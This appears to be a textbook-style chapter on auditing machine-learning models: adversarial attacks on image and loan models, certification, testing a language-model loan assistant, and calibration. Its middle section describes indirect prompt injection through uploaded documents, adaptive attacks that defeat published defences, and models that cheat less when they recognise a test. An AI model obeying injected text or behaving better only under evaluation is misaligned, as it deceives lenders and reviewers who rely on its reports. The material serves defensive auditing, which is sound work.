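The simplest mistake is to stop the attack too early. Djilani and colleagues tested two models that detect malicious web addresses, and raising the number of search rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the models' accuracy under attack. The auditor should keep extending the search until doing so no longer lowers the model's accuracy.

Another mistake is to take a failed gradient attack as evidence of robustness when the defence has hidden the gradient, a problem researchers call gradient masking. If a developer rounds a neural network's inputs before the network processes them, the gradient becomes zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow, but the network may still make the same mistakes. One warning sign is that a query-based attack does better than a gradient attack, even though the gradient attack has more information.

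Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make evaluations less dependent on each researcher's choices. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes, a search for the nearest point where the prediction changes, and a query-based attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack then became the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank image models.

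A standard test can overestimate the robustness of a defence its designers didn't anticipate. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that pairs every real category with a dummy one. The system is trained to place altered pictures of cats in "dummy cat", which it then counts as "cat". AutoAttack, the standard test, only pushes a picture out of its true category, so the picture usually ends up in the matching dummy and is still counted correctly. Yu and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack that pushes the picture away from both categories, and the defence's measured accuracy fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

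Talluri (2026), an independent researcher who reviewed nine earlier works, objects that most tests limit changes in only one mathematical way, whereas real attackers can also rotate, compress or redraw an image. One of those works tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, and their accuracy against the worst of the nine was below random guessing. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue against equating robustness with accuracy under one attack protocol. They propose a measure that needs no attack, based on whether a model is most sensitive to the parts of an image that contain visible structure. It ranked about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as attack-based tests did. That may be good enough for screening, but the measure doesn't show how many cases an attacker could change, and it can't be used on the loan model because it needs gradients.

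Even by the standard test, image models remain far from robust. Bunzel (2026) examined RobustBench's 186 models, the newest from 2024, in *VanillaBench*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, which may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On the larger ImageNet collection, the best result under attack is 62.12%, with changes of up to 4. On unaltered images, the robust models are less accurate than standard models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

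Results also depend on how much computation the evaluator uses. To save time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omitted one of AutoAttack's four parts, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and tested a quarter of the images. The paper argues that vulnerable images usually fail within a few steps. That is plausible, but the paper's figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

### FraudBench: when to enforce the rules

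Financial records must satisfy rules that images don't. For example, the monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332. If an attack changes only the amount, to $9,000, the record is inconsistent, and the lender's software could reject it before the model scores it.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much the treatment of such rules affects the result. They used four public datasets and three protocols:

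- In the unconstrained protocol, the attack may produce any record within the size limit.
- In the filtering protocol, the evaluator runs the same attack and discards the invalid records afterwards.
- In the constraint-aware protocol, the evaluator repairs the record after every step of the attack, for instance by recalculating the instalment. A stricter version also freezes the fields that an attacker couldn't change, such as bureau records.

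The main experiments used a form of projected gradient descent to attack a small neural network. The last three columns of the table give the number of valid records whose predictions changed, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Filtered afterwards | Repaired during attack | Repaired, some fields frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.0 | – | – |
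| Online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club test set of about 26,800 loans, running an unconstrained attack and then filtering out invalid records would have left 3.7 realistic successes. The strictest protocol found 2,832.3 with the same limit on the size of changes. The unconstrained attack also changed many predictions, but only about one in a thousand of the altered records was valid. Filtering therefore made the model look safer than it was, because the attack rarely produced valid records.

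Freezing fields increased the number of valid successes for Lending Club. The published rates imply that the attack changed about 2,830 predictions either way, but only 73% of those records were valid with repairs alone, while all of them were valid with frozen fields. This is probably because the attack could no longer break rules that the repairs didn't cover. On the online payments, freezing fields nearly eliminated the successes because the attacker could no longer change most of the inputs that mattered. An auditor therefore has to get both the rules and the list of changeable fields right.

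FraudBench also compared defences by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A random classifier would score the share of positive cases, which is 0.20 for Lending Club. The results under attack use the strictest protocol, except those for card payments, whose anonymised columns have no rules to enforce.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
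|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

The undefended model did worse than chance on Lending Club. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, helped on all three datasets with rules. Clipping, which pulls in values more than three standard deviations from the average, didn't help on any dataset. This isn't surprising, because the attack moved each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The ensemble, which averages the predictions of three kinds of model, did best on card payments and badly elsewhere.

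The adversarial training result needs a second test because Zeng and colleagues trained and evaluated the model with the same kind of attack and the same limit. The model may have learned to resist that attack in particular. On Lending Club, the defended model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did without one. That could be a real improvement, but an auditor should use a query-based attack to rule out gradient masking.

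The headline figures also don't apply directly to the lender's tree-based model, because FraudBench tested XGBoost only with query-based attacks and only under the unconstrained and filtering protocols. The choice of protocol affected which model looked best. On the online payments, XGBoost came last of three models in the unconstrained test and first after filtering.

### The result for the loan model

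The auditor starts with the 440 defaulters the model flagged. The other 560 already pass without a review, so they have no reason to manipulate their applications. For each of the 440, the auditor searches within the limits for a loan purpose and stated income that bring the score below 0.20. The auditor runs every altered application through a copy of the full pipeline, which recalculates fields such as the debt-to-income ratio.

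The search frees 79 of the 440 flagged defaulters from review, or 18% (95% interval about 14% to 22%). The model would then flag 361 of the 1,000 defaulters, and its true-positive rate would fall from 44% to 36%.

This result doesn't refute the lender's original claim, which excluded deliberate manipulation. Suppose the auditor had also fixed a second claim in advance, that the model flags at least 40% of defaulters even if all of them use these two fields to avoid review. That claim would fail, because the interval for the rate under attack runs from 33.1% to 39.1%.

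In practice, not every defaulter will lie. At $300 saved per flagged defaulter and $60 per review, the reviews now save $132,000 a month and cost $120,000. Each defaulter who escapes review costs the lender a net $240, because it loses $300 but avoids paying for a review. The $12,000 surplus would disappear if 50 defaulters a month escaped review. The lender can use that figure to decide how much to spend on checking incomes.

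As in the stress tests, the old outcomes stay valid only if the borrower's actual circumstances don't change, as when the borrower gives a false income or loan purpose. Paying off a debt does change them, and it isn't an attack, because the borrower's risk may fall along with the score.

### Failed attacks and formal certification

The search found no way to get the other 361 defaulters past the model, but a better search might. When Djilani and colleagues tested a random forest, another tree-based model, on Lending Club data, a direct attack reduced its true-positive rate from 64.6% to 27.5%. Inputs built against a neural network reduced it to 6.5%, so the direct attack had missed many weaknesses. In FraudBench, one query-based attack left XGBoost with a score of 0.774 on card payments, while another cut it to 0.002, although the second may have made larger changes to the inputs.

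Formal certification replaces the search with a proof that no change within stated limits can alter the decision. This is fairly easy for the loan model when only two fields can change. For a given loan purpose, the score changes only when income crosses a split, either on income itself or on the debt-to-income ratio, so the auditor needs to test only one income in each interval between splits. If an applicant's permitted range contains 60 splits, it has 61 intervals. With 12 loan purposes, that makes 732 versions of the application, or about 264,000 for all 361 defaulters, which a computer can score in minutes. If none scores below 0.20, the auditor has proved that these defaulters can't alter the decision by changing the two fields within the limits.

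Ten changeable fields would produce far too many combinations to test one by one. Formal verification tools can rule out whole ranges at once, but NIST notes that they require a lot of computation. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of an input and uses the most common prediction. If the majority is large enough, no sufficiently small change can overturn it. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which is usually less accurate than the original.

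A certificate covers only the changes the auditor specified. It wouldn't cover an applicant who opened new accounts, for example, if the auditor hadn't included that change. It also doesn't show that the model's predictions are accurate. A model that flagged every applicant for review would pass in every case, because no change would let an applicant avoid review.

Verification software can be wrong too. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established tools for verifying neural networks. The loan auditor can test a verifier on the 79 defaulters' applications that have already been successfully altered to escape review. If it certifies that no change within the same limits would let one of those defaulters escape, it is faulty.

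## Testing a system built on a language model against hostile inputs

The auditor could prove something about the 361 defaulters because an applicant could change only two fields. Suppose the lender adds an assistant built on a language model. It answers applicants' questions in a chat, reads the payslips and bank statements they upload, and fills in a summary with an "income verified" box for the human reviewer. An applicant who can't get a score below 0.20 might try to manipulate the assistant instead, and the auditor can't list every text the applicant could write.

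### Why text is harder to test

For images and tables, the auditor can limit how far an attack moves each number. Text has no natural measure of how large a change is. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning intact. The auditor also can't test every possible input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token passages.

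Gradient attacks work well on images but are unreliable against language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. One well-known gradient attack needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues recommend methods that work directly on the text, and note that skilled people routinely do better than automated attacks.

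The output is also text, so someone has to read a reply to decide whether it is harmful, whereas a loan score only has to be compared with 0.20.

The third difficulty is that the model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as tokens. When the lender instructs the model to summarise a payslip, nothing guarantees that it will treat a sentence inside the payslip only as data.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), defines the usual terms. In a jailbreak, a user writes messages meant to bypass the restrictions on a model's output. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits the way a system combines untrusted text with instructions from someone more trusted. The injection is indirect if the attacker puts the text in something the system will read, such as a document, email or web page. For example, an applicant jailbreaks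 the assistant by persuading it to help with a forged payslip. If an applicant instead uploads a bank statement with hidden text addressed to the assistant, that is an attempted indirect prompt injection, and the victim is the reviewer who relies on the assistant's summary.

### Harmful outcomes and the system under test

General lists of forbidden topics are a poor starting point for this audit, because most of the harm the assistant could do is specific to lending. The auditor lists the outcomes the lender can't accept and decides how to recognise each one. The taxonomy's four kinds of attacker goal help to check for gaps:

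| Harmful outcome | Attacker's goal | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ticks "income verified" without a payroll check | Integrity violation | Box ticked, but no check in the log |
| A reply contains another borrower's details | Privacy compromise | Details of a made-up borrower appear in the chat |
| The assistant helps someone forge a payslip | Misuse enablement | A judge reads the reply |
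| An uploaded file stops the assistant from producing summaries | Availability breakdown | No summary after ten minutes |

A program can detect three of these from the logs and replies, so only the third needs a judge.

The auditor then tests a copy of the whole assistant, with its tools, filters and permissions, on made-up borrowers. Published results for the underlying model are a poor substitute, because an attack's success can depend on the setup around the model. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a published test report) for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

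Filters and tools can also change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent (a system that can take actions through tools) without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. The lender's assistant might be safer than these tests suggest if it has good filters, or less safe if it has more powerful tools.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

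A fixed test set is a collection of known attacks that the auditor can run with little effort and repeat whenever the assistant changes. Any attack that still works is a real problem for the lender, but if they all fail, the developers may have blocked only those particular attacks.

A good test result can be misleading. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose an attack that seemed likely to beat it. Some attacks used a second language model to propose texts, score the results and revise the most promising texts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

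Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on the user's task. The first marks untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from, and the second repeats the user's request after that text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

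These attackers had a lot of computing power, because the study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A dishonest loan applicant has less, but a weaker attacker can also do a lot of damage. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used attackers who could only see the outcome of each attempt and revise their text. Defences that did best against fixed attacks still let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. The researchers were proposing a rival defence, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in the others, but their result agrees with that of the larger study.

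The lender's auditor should run the fixed set of hostile inputs first, then use an automated attacker, then bring in people who know both lending and language models. The robustness claim needs to state how much time and how many attempts the testers get. For example, the claim might be that no tester with 40 hours and 500 attempts can get the assistant to tick "income verified" without a payroll check, and one success within those limits would refute it.

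### What competitions have found in agents

The largest body of evidence on agents comes from two public competitions organised by the security company Gray Swan. In the first, in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, so the lender's auditor should probably spend more time on uploaded documents than on the chat.

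*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. This requirement is realistic because a loan reviewer would see the summary but probably not the log. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

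The overall success rates of 12.7% in the first competition and 3.2% in the second aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of user sessions and the second a share of attempts. Participants in the second competition could also see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 8,648 successes in that competition were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. An auditor therefore has to state the denominator when reporting a success rate.

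Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, resisting 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The lender needs both numbers because an applicant has to find only one method that works.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model on this test, worked on Opus 4.5. So an auditor learns very little from finding that attacks collected on a weak stand-in model fail on the real assistant.

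The participants had some advantages over real attackers, such as seeing the conversation in advance and knowing exactly which action to cause. The organisers had also asked for the suppliers' filters to be turned off. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often attacks succeed in practice.

Newer models are harder to attack. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. But the lender's assistant has its own tools and documents, so it still needs testing.

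### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A broker who can upload a hundred documents is therefore a serious threat to an assistant that resists 99% of attacks.

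Real attack attempts are usually not independent. In the graphical interface, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and been practically 100% long before the 200th. It probably rose more slowly because some attacks work often and others hardly ever do. The auditor should measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts directly, because a formula that assumes independence can be far off when it uses the average single-attempt rate.

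Suppose instead that the auditor uploads one hostile document 1,000 times and it never works. The highest success rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. If applicants tried this document 100 times a month, it could still succeed about once every three months.

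The bound covers only that document, on that version of the assistant. A different document might work every time, and the supplier might change the model without notice. The bound also holds only if repeated trials can give different results. A language model's output is usually partly random, but if the assistant always gives the same answer to the same input, or reuses stored answers, 1,000 identical uploads amount to one trial.

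When no attack succeeds in 129 different scenarios, the same approximation gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate, but only if the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the system will face. Nobody can draw such a sample, because attackers choose what works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

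### Checking the judge and counting wrongful refusals

People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so most large tests use an automated judge, usually a second language model with written criteria. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the agent's actions and a language model to score its final reply from 0 to 10. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks. The language model didn't see the attacker's text, which also kept that text from influencing its score. The researchers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

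When few attacks succeed, small judging errors can greatly distort the count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks on the lender's assistant succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly reports 2% of the failures would report 288 successes, 90 real and 198 false, which is nearly three times the true number. The auditor can have staff read all 288 to remove the false reports. To estimate how often the judge misses a success, the auditor can give it a few hundred replies that staff have already labelled as harmful.

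In the 2025 competition, automated judges made the first decision and human experts heard appeals. That is a sensible way to award prizes, but participants had little reason to appeal when their attack was wrongly scored as a success. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

An assistant that refused every request would resist every attack, so the auditor also counts the legitimate requests that the system under test refuses. The best test cases are harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a letter from a bank asking the reader to disregard an earlier statement. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless uploads and each of the 2,000 applicants flagged per month sends one document, the filter will delay about 40 applicants a month.

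The count of harmless requests refused or blocked has to cover the whole system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But it says the separate filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless uses. A test of the model alone would miss the requests that these filters block.

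### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports adding a sentence that told Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark, after which its cheating rate in one test environment fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice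 calls the work tentative, and cheating on a task is different from obeying a hostile document. Still, if the lender's assistant can tell test applications from real ones, 1,000 failed attacks put an upper bound on the success rate only in tests, and the rate in real use could be higher. The auditor can make the test harder to recognise by modelling the made-up applications on real ones, and can run the same attacks with and without a sentence announcing a test. A difference would show that the assistant's behaviour depends on such cues. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that recognising a test has no effect, because the model might have recognised it both times.

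## Checking whether predicted probabilities match outcomes

The lender's threshold of 0.20 makes sense only if the scores match actual default rates. At $60 per review and $300 saved per flagged defaulter, a review covers its cost when the risk of default is at least 60/300, or 20%. If borrowers with a score of 0.20 actually defaulted 10% of the time, the lender would lose an average of $30 on each review of these borrowers.

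A model is calibrated if, for every score *p*:

P(default | score = *p*) = *p*

If a model is well calibrated, one in ten loans with a score of 0.10 should default. Such a model can still rank borrowers badly. In the audited month, 10% of borrowers defaulted, so a model that gave every loan a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of only 0.5. Conversely, a model that gave every defaulter 0.02 and every other borrower 0.01 would have an AUROC of 1 but understate the defaulters' risk fiftyfold.

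### Three bands of scores

The auditor groups the month's 10,000 loans by score and compares the average prediction in each band with what happened.

| Band | Loans | Average prediction | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 5,000 | 3% | 150 | 200 | 4% (3.5–4.5%) |
| Middle | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 360 | 12% (10.8–13.2%) |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 28% | 560 | 440 | 22% (20.2–23.8%) |
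| All | 10,000 | 10.1% | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

The model looks almost perfect overall only because its errors cancel. A reliability diagram shows these errors by plotting the average prediction in each band against the actual default rate. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the low and middle bands lie slightly above it, and the flagged band six points below. No interval includes the model's prediction, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the gaps.

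The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each band:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |average prediction in *b* − actual rate in *b*|

For the loan model, this is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.023.

Suppose the lender adds each borrower's expected loss to the price of the loan, and a default costs it $5,000 on average. Flagged borrowers pay $1,400 for their risk when $1,100 would cover it. Low-band borrowers pay $150 when they should pay $200, and middle-band borrowers pay $500 when they should pay $600. The flagged borrowers overpay by $600,000 and the others underpay by $550,000, so the lender's accounts hardly show a problem. If a competitor offered the flagged borrowers a fair price and they left, the lender would be $550,000 short on the rest.

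Miscalibration also distorts the estimate of the true-positive rate that the auditor makes before outcomes arrive. The scores predict 1,010 defaults, 560 of them among flagged loans, so the auditor would estimate 55% instead of the correct 44%.

Reviewers may have caused part of the gap in the flagged band by preventing defaults. If they prevented 60, the rate without reviews would have been 25%, and the model overstated the risk by three points, not six.

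### Intercept, slope and the Brier score

The calibration intercept and slope summarise the errors without using bands. Both use the log-odds of a score, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The intercept is the constant that the auditor must add to every loan's log-odds to make the predicted number of defaults match the actual number. For the slope, the auditor fits a logistic regression and reports *b*:

log-odds of default = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score

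A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If every loan had the average score of its band, the loan model would have an intercept of −0.01 and a slope of 0.74. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, too low for safe borrowers and too high for risky ones. The slope may not reveal a bend in the relationship between scores and defaults. Here, the fitted line predicts a default rate of 10.6% for the middle band, but the actual rate was 12%.

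*Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), a study of predictions about crypto tokens, estimates both measures this way and groups its data by date when calculating the uncertainty. A lender with several months of loans should do the same, because borrowers in the same month face the same economy.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with *y* equal to 1 for a default and 0 otherwise:

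Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

A model gets the lowest expected Brier score by predicting the true probability. But the score also depends on how well the model separates borrowers who default from those who repay, so it is a poor measure of calibration by itself. The loan model scores 0.086. With the right probability in each band it would score 0.085, a difference smaller than the margin of error of 0.004.

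### Why the ECE depends on the bands

Merging the middle and flagged bands would lower the ECE from 0.023 to 0.011, because their opposite errors would partly cancel. Putting all the loans in one band would lower it to 0.001.

In practice, the choice of bands often has a smaller effect. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares five ways of dividing the same predictions into bands, with results from 0.133 to 0.156. The original model did worse than two recalibrated versions under all five. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers clinical risk models, compares bands of equal width with bands containing equal numbers of patients in 1,248 group-level results. The average ECE was 0.069 with equal widths and 0.076 with equal numbers, and the two methods ranked the results almost identically. So the choice of bands rarely changes which model looks better, but it can determine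 whether a model meets a fixed limit. *KAISEN* also warns that an audit reporting only the ECE will understate the worst errors. For example, the loan model's ECE of 0.023 does not reveal a six-point gap.

The ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance moves each band's default rate above or below the prediction, and deviations in either direction add to the ECE. With 1,000 loans in ten equal bands, a perfectly calibrated lending model would typically have an ECE of about 0.02. With the audited month's 10,000 loans and three bands, it would be about 0.004, so most of the loan model's ECE of 0.023 is real miscalibration.

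### Alternatives proposed in 2026

No method can estimate calibration error reliably without assumptions, as Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. The true default rate might jump up and down between neighbouring scores, and no sample would be large enough to rule that out. They propose rankECE, which needs no bands. The auditor sorts the loans by score, subtracts each score from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products:

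rankECE = (1/*n*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × (*yᵢ₊₁* − *pᵢ₊₁*)

If the model is calibrated, the products average about zero. If it overstates the risk of a whole range of loans, neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign, so the average is positive. This average estimates the squared calibration error and, unlike the version with bands, can't systematically overstate it.

Chatterjee and Barber also turn rankECE into a test for perfect calibration. It can find errors that change direction too often for wide bands to show, but it often misses broad errors like the loan model's. With 10,000 loans and the gaps in the table, the test at the 5% level would detect the problem only about one time in five, while simply comparing 28% with 22% detects it easily.

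In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) train a second model on part of the data to predict whether each score is too high or too low. On the remaining data, they measure how far outcomes differ from the scores in the predicted direction. A poor second model can only lower the expected result, so the method tends to understate the error. For the lender, the second model would only have to learn that scores are too low in the lower two bands and too high in the flagged one, and the result would again be about 0.023.

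One study compared 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 real classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that the true calibration error was known. For the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE), the default version of V-ECE was about as accurate as using 15 bands of equal size. Most methods that reuse the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error 69% to 98% of the time, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. Most of the classifiers were already well calibrated, so the results are less informative about badly calibrated ones.

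For a yes-or-no outcome like default, equal-sized bands are therefore good enough, and they are easier to explain. V-ECE is a useful second check when the result is close to the limit. If the error is above the limit under both methods, the choice of method hardly matters.

### What to report

The auditor should fix the bands before seeing the outcomes. Ten bands with equal numbers of loans are a reasonable default, with an extra boundary at the threshold. The report should include the reliability diagram, the number of loans and an interval for each band, and the following summary, shown here for the three bands:

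| Measure | Loan model | 95% interval | If perfectly calibrated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibration intercept | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.81 | 1 |
| ECE | 0.023 | 0.017 to 0.029 | about 0.004 |
| Largest gap | 6.0 points | 4.2 to 7.8 | about 1 point |
| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.082 to 0.090 | 0.085 |

For the Brier score, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) calculates the interval from the spread of the individual squared errors. For a version of the ECE that doesn't use bands, it redraws the sample many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The auditor can also redraw the loans for the ordinary ECE, but this doesn't remove the upward bias, whose size is shown in the last column. For the ECE and the largest gap, the auditor fills in that column by simulating outcomes from the model's own scores and recalculating the measure. The Brier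 score of 0.085 is what the model would get if it predicted the actual default rate in each band.

The acceptance criterion should apply to the loans where an error matters most. For example, the lender might require the default rate of flagged loans to be within 3 percentage points of the predicted rate. The loan model fails this criterion because the whole interval for the gap between the two rates is above 3 points.

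### Groups and the threshold

A model can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated for every group. Suppose it predicts an average default rate of 9.7% for group A and 11.7% for group B, but the actual rates are 9% and 14%. The model overstates group A's risk by 0.7 percentage points and understates group B's by 2.3. The auditor should therefore draw a reliability diagram for each group.

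Comparing the groups' ECEs can mislead because the upward bias is larger in smaller groups. With ten bands each, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE roughly twice as high for group B's 2,000 loans as for group A's 8,000. Comparing the gaps band by band, with their intervals, is safer. Even a model that is calibrated in every group will usually have unequal error rates if the groups default at different rates, so whoever chooses the fairness metric has to decide between calibration and equal error rates.

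The auditor also checks calibration near the 0.20 threshold, where a small error can change the decision. The average for all flagged loans is little help because many score far above the threshold. Suppose 600 loans scored between 0.18 and 0.22, and 108 of them (18%) defaulted. At that default rate, the lender loses $6 on each review. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 21%, so the true rate could be 20%. Reducing the margin of error to 2 percentage points would take about 1,400 loans in this score range, or more than two months of lending.

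### How shift breaks calibration

When defaults become more common, the scores are too low for everyone, as happened with the LendingClub loans. Calibration can also fail when only the mix of borrowers changes. Suppose that, among loans with a score of 0.10, salaried borrowers default 8% of the time and self-employed borrowers 18%. If 20% of these borrowers are self-employed, the overall default rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%, as predicted. If 50% are self-employed, it is 13%, although neither group's default rate has changed.

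Experiments by Ovadia and colleagues in 2019 made the problem widely known. As the researchers altered images and other data more strongly, the models' calibration got worse, even after adjustments that had worked on unaltered data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reproduces some of the results in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

Recent language models have the same weakness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered each question several times. The researchers took the most common answer and averaged the confidence the model had stated for it. The ECE was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training in calibration reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large. Some of the difference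 may arise because the unfamiliar questions were harder.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

The lender's assistant reads figures from payslips, and reviewers need to know which ones to check. Here the predicted event is that an answer is correct, so a calibrated assistant is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The auditor can measure confidence in several ways:

- Token probability is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Many suppliers don't reveal it.
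- Stated confidence is a number that the model gives when asked how sure it is. In a variant called P(True), which *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes, the auditor asks whether a proposed answer is true and reads off the probability of "true".
- Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one.

Token probabilities often become less reliable when developers train a model to follow instructions. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found this in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, a study of 30 models. Token probabilities also depend on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt used to measure its probability, and the average probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset,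 this change switched which had the lower ECE, token probability or stated confidence. The auditor should therefore measure confidence using the same prompt as the deployed assistant.

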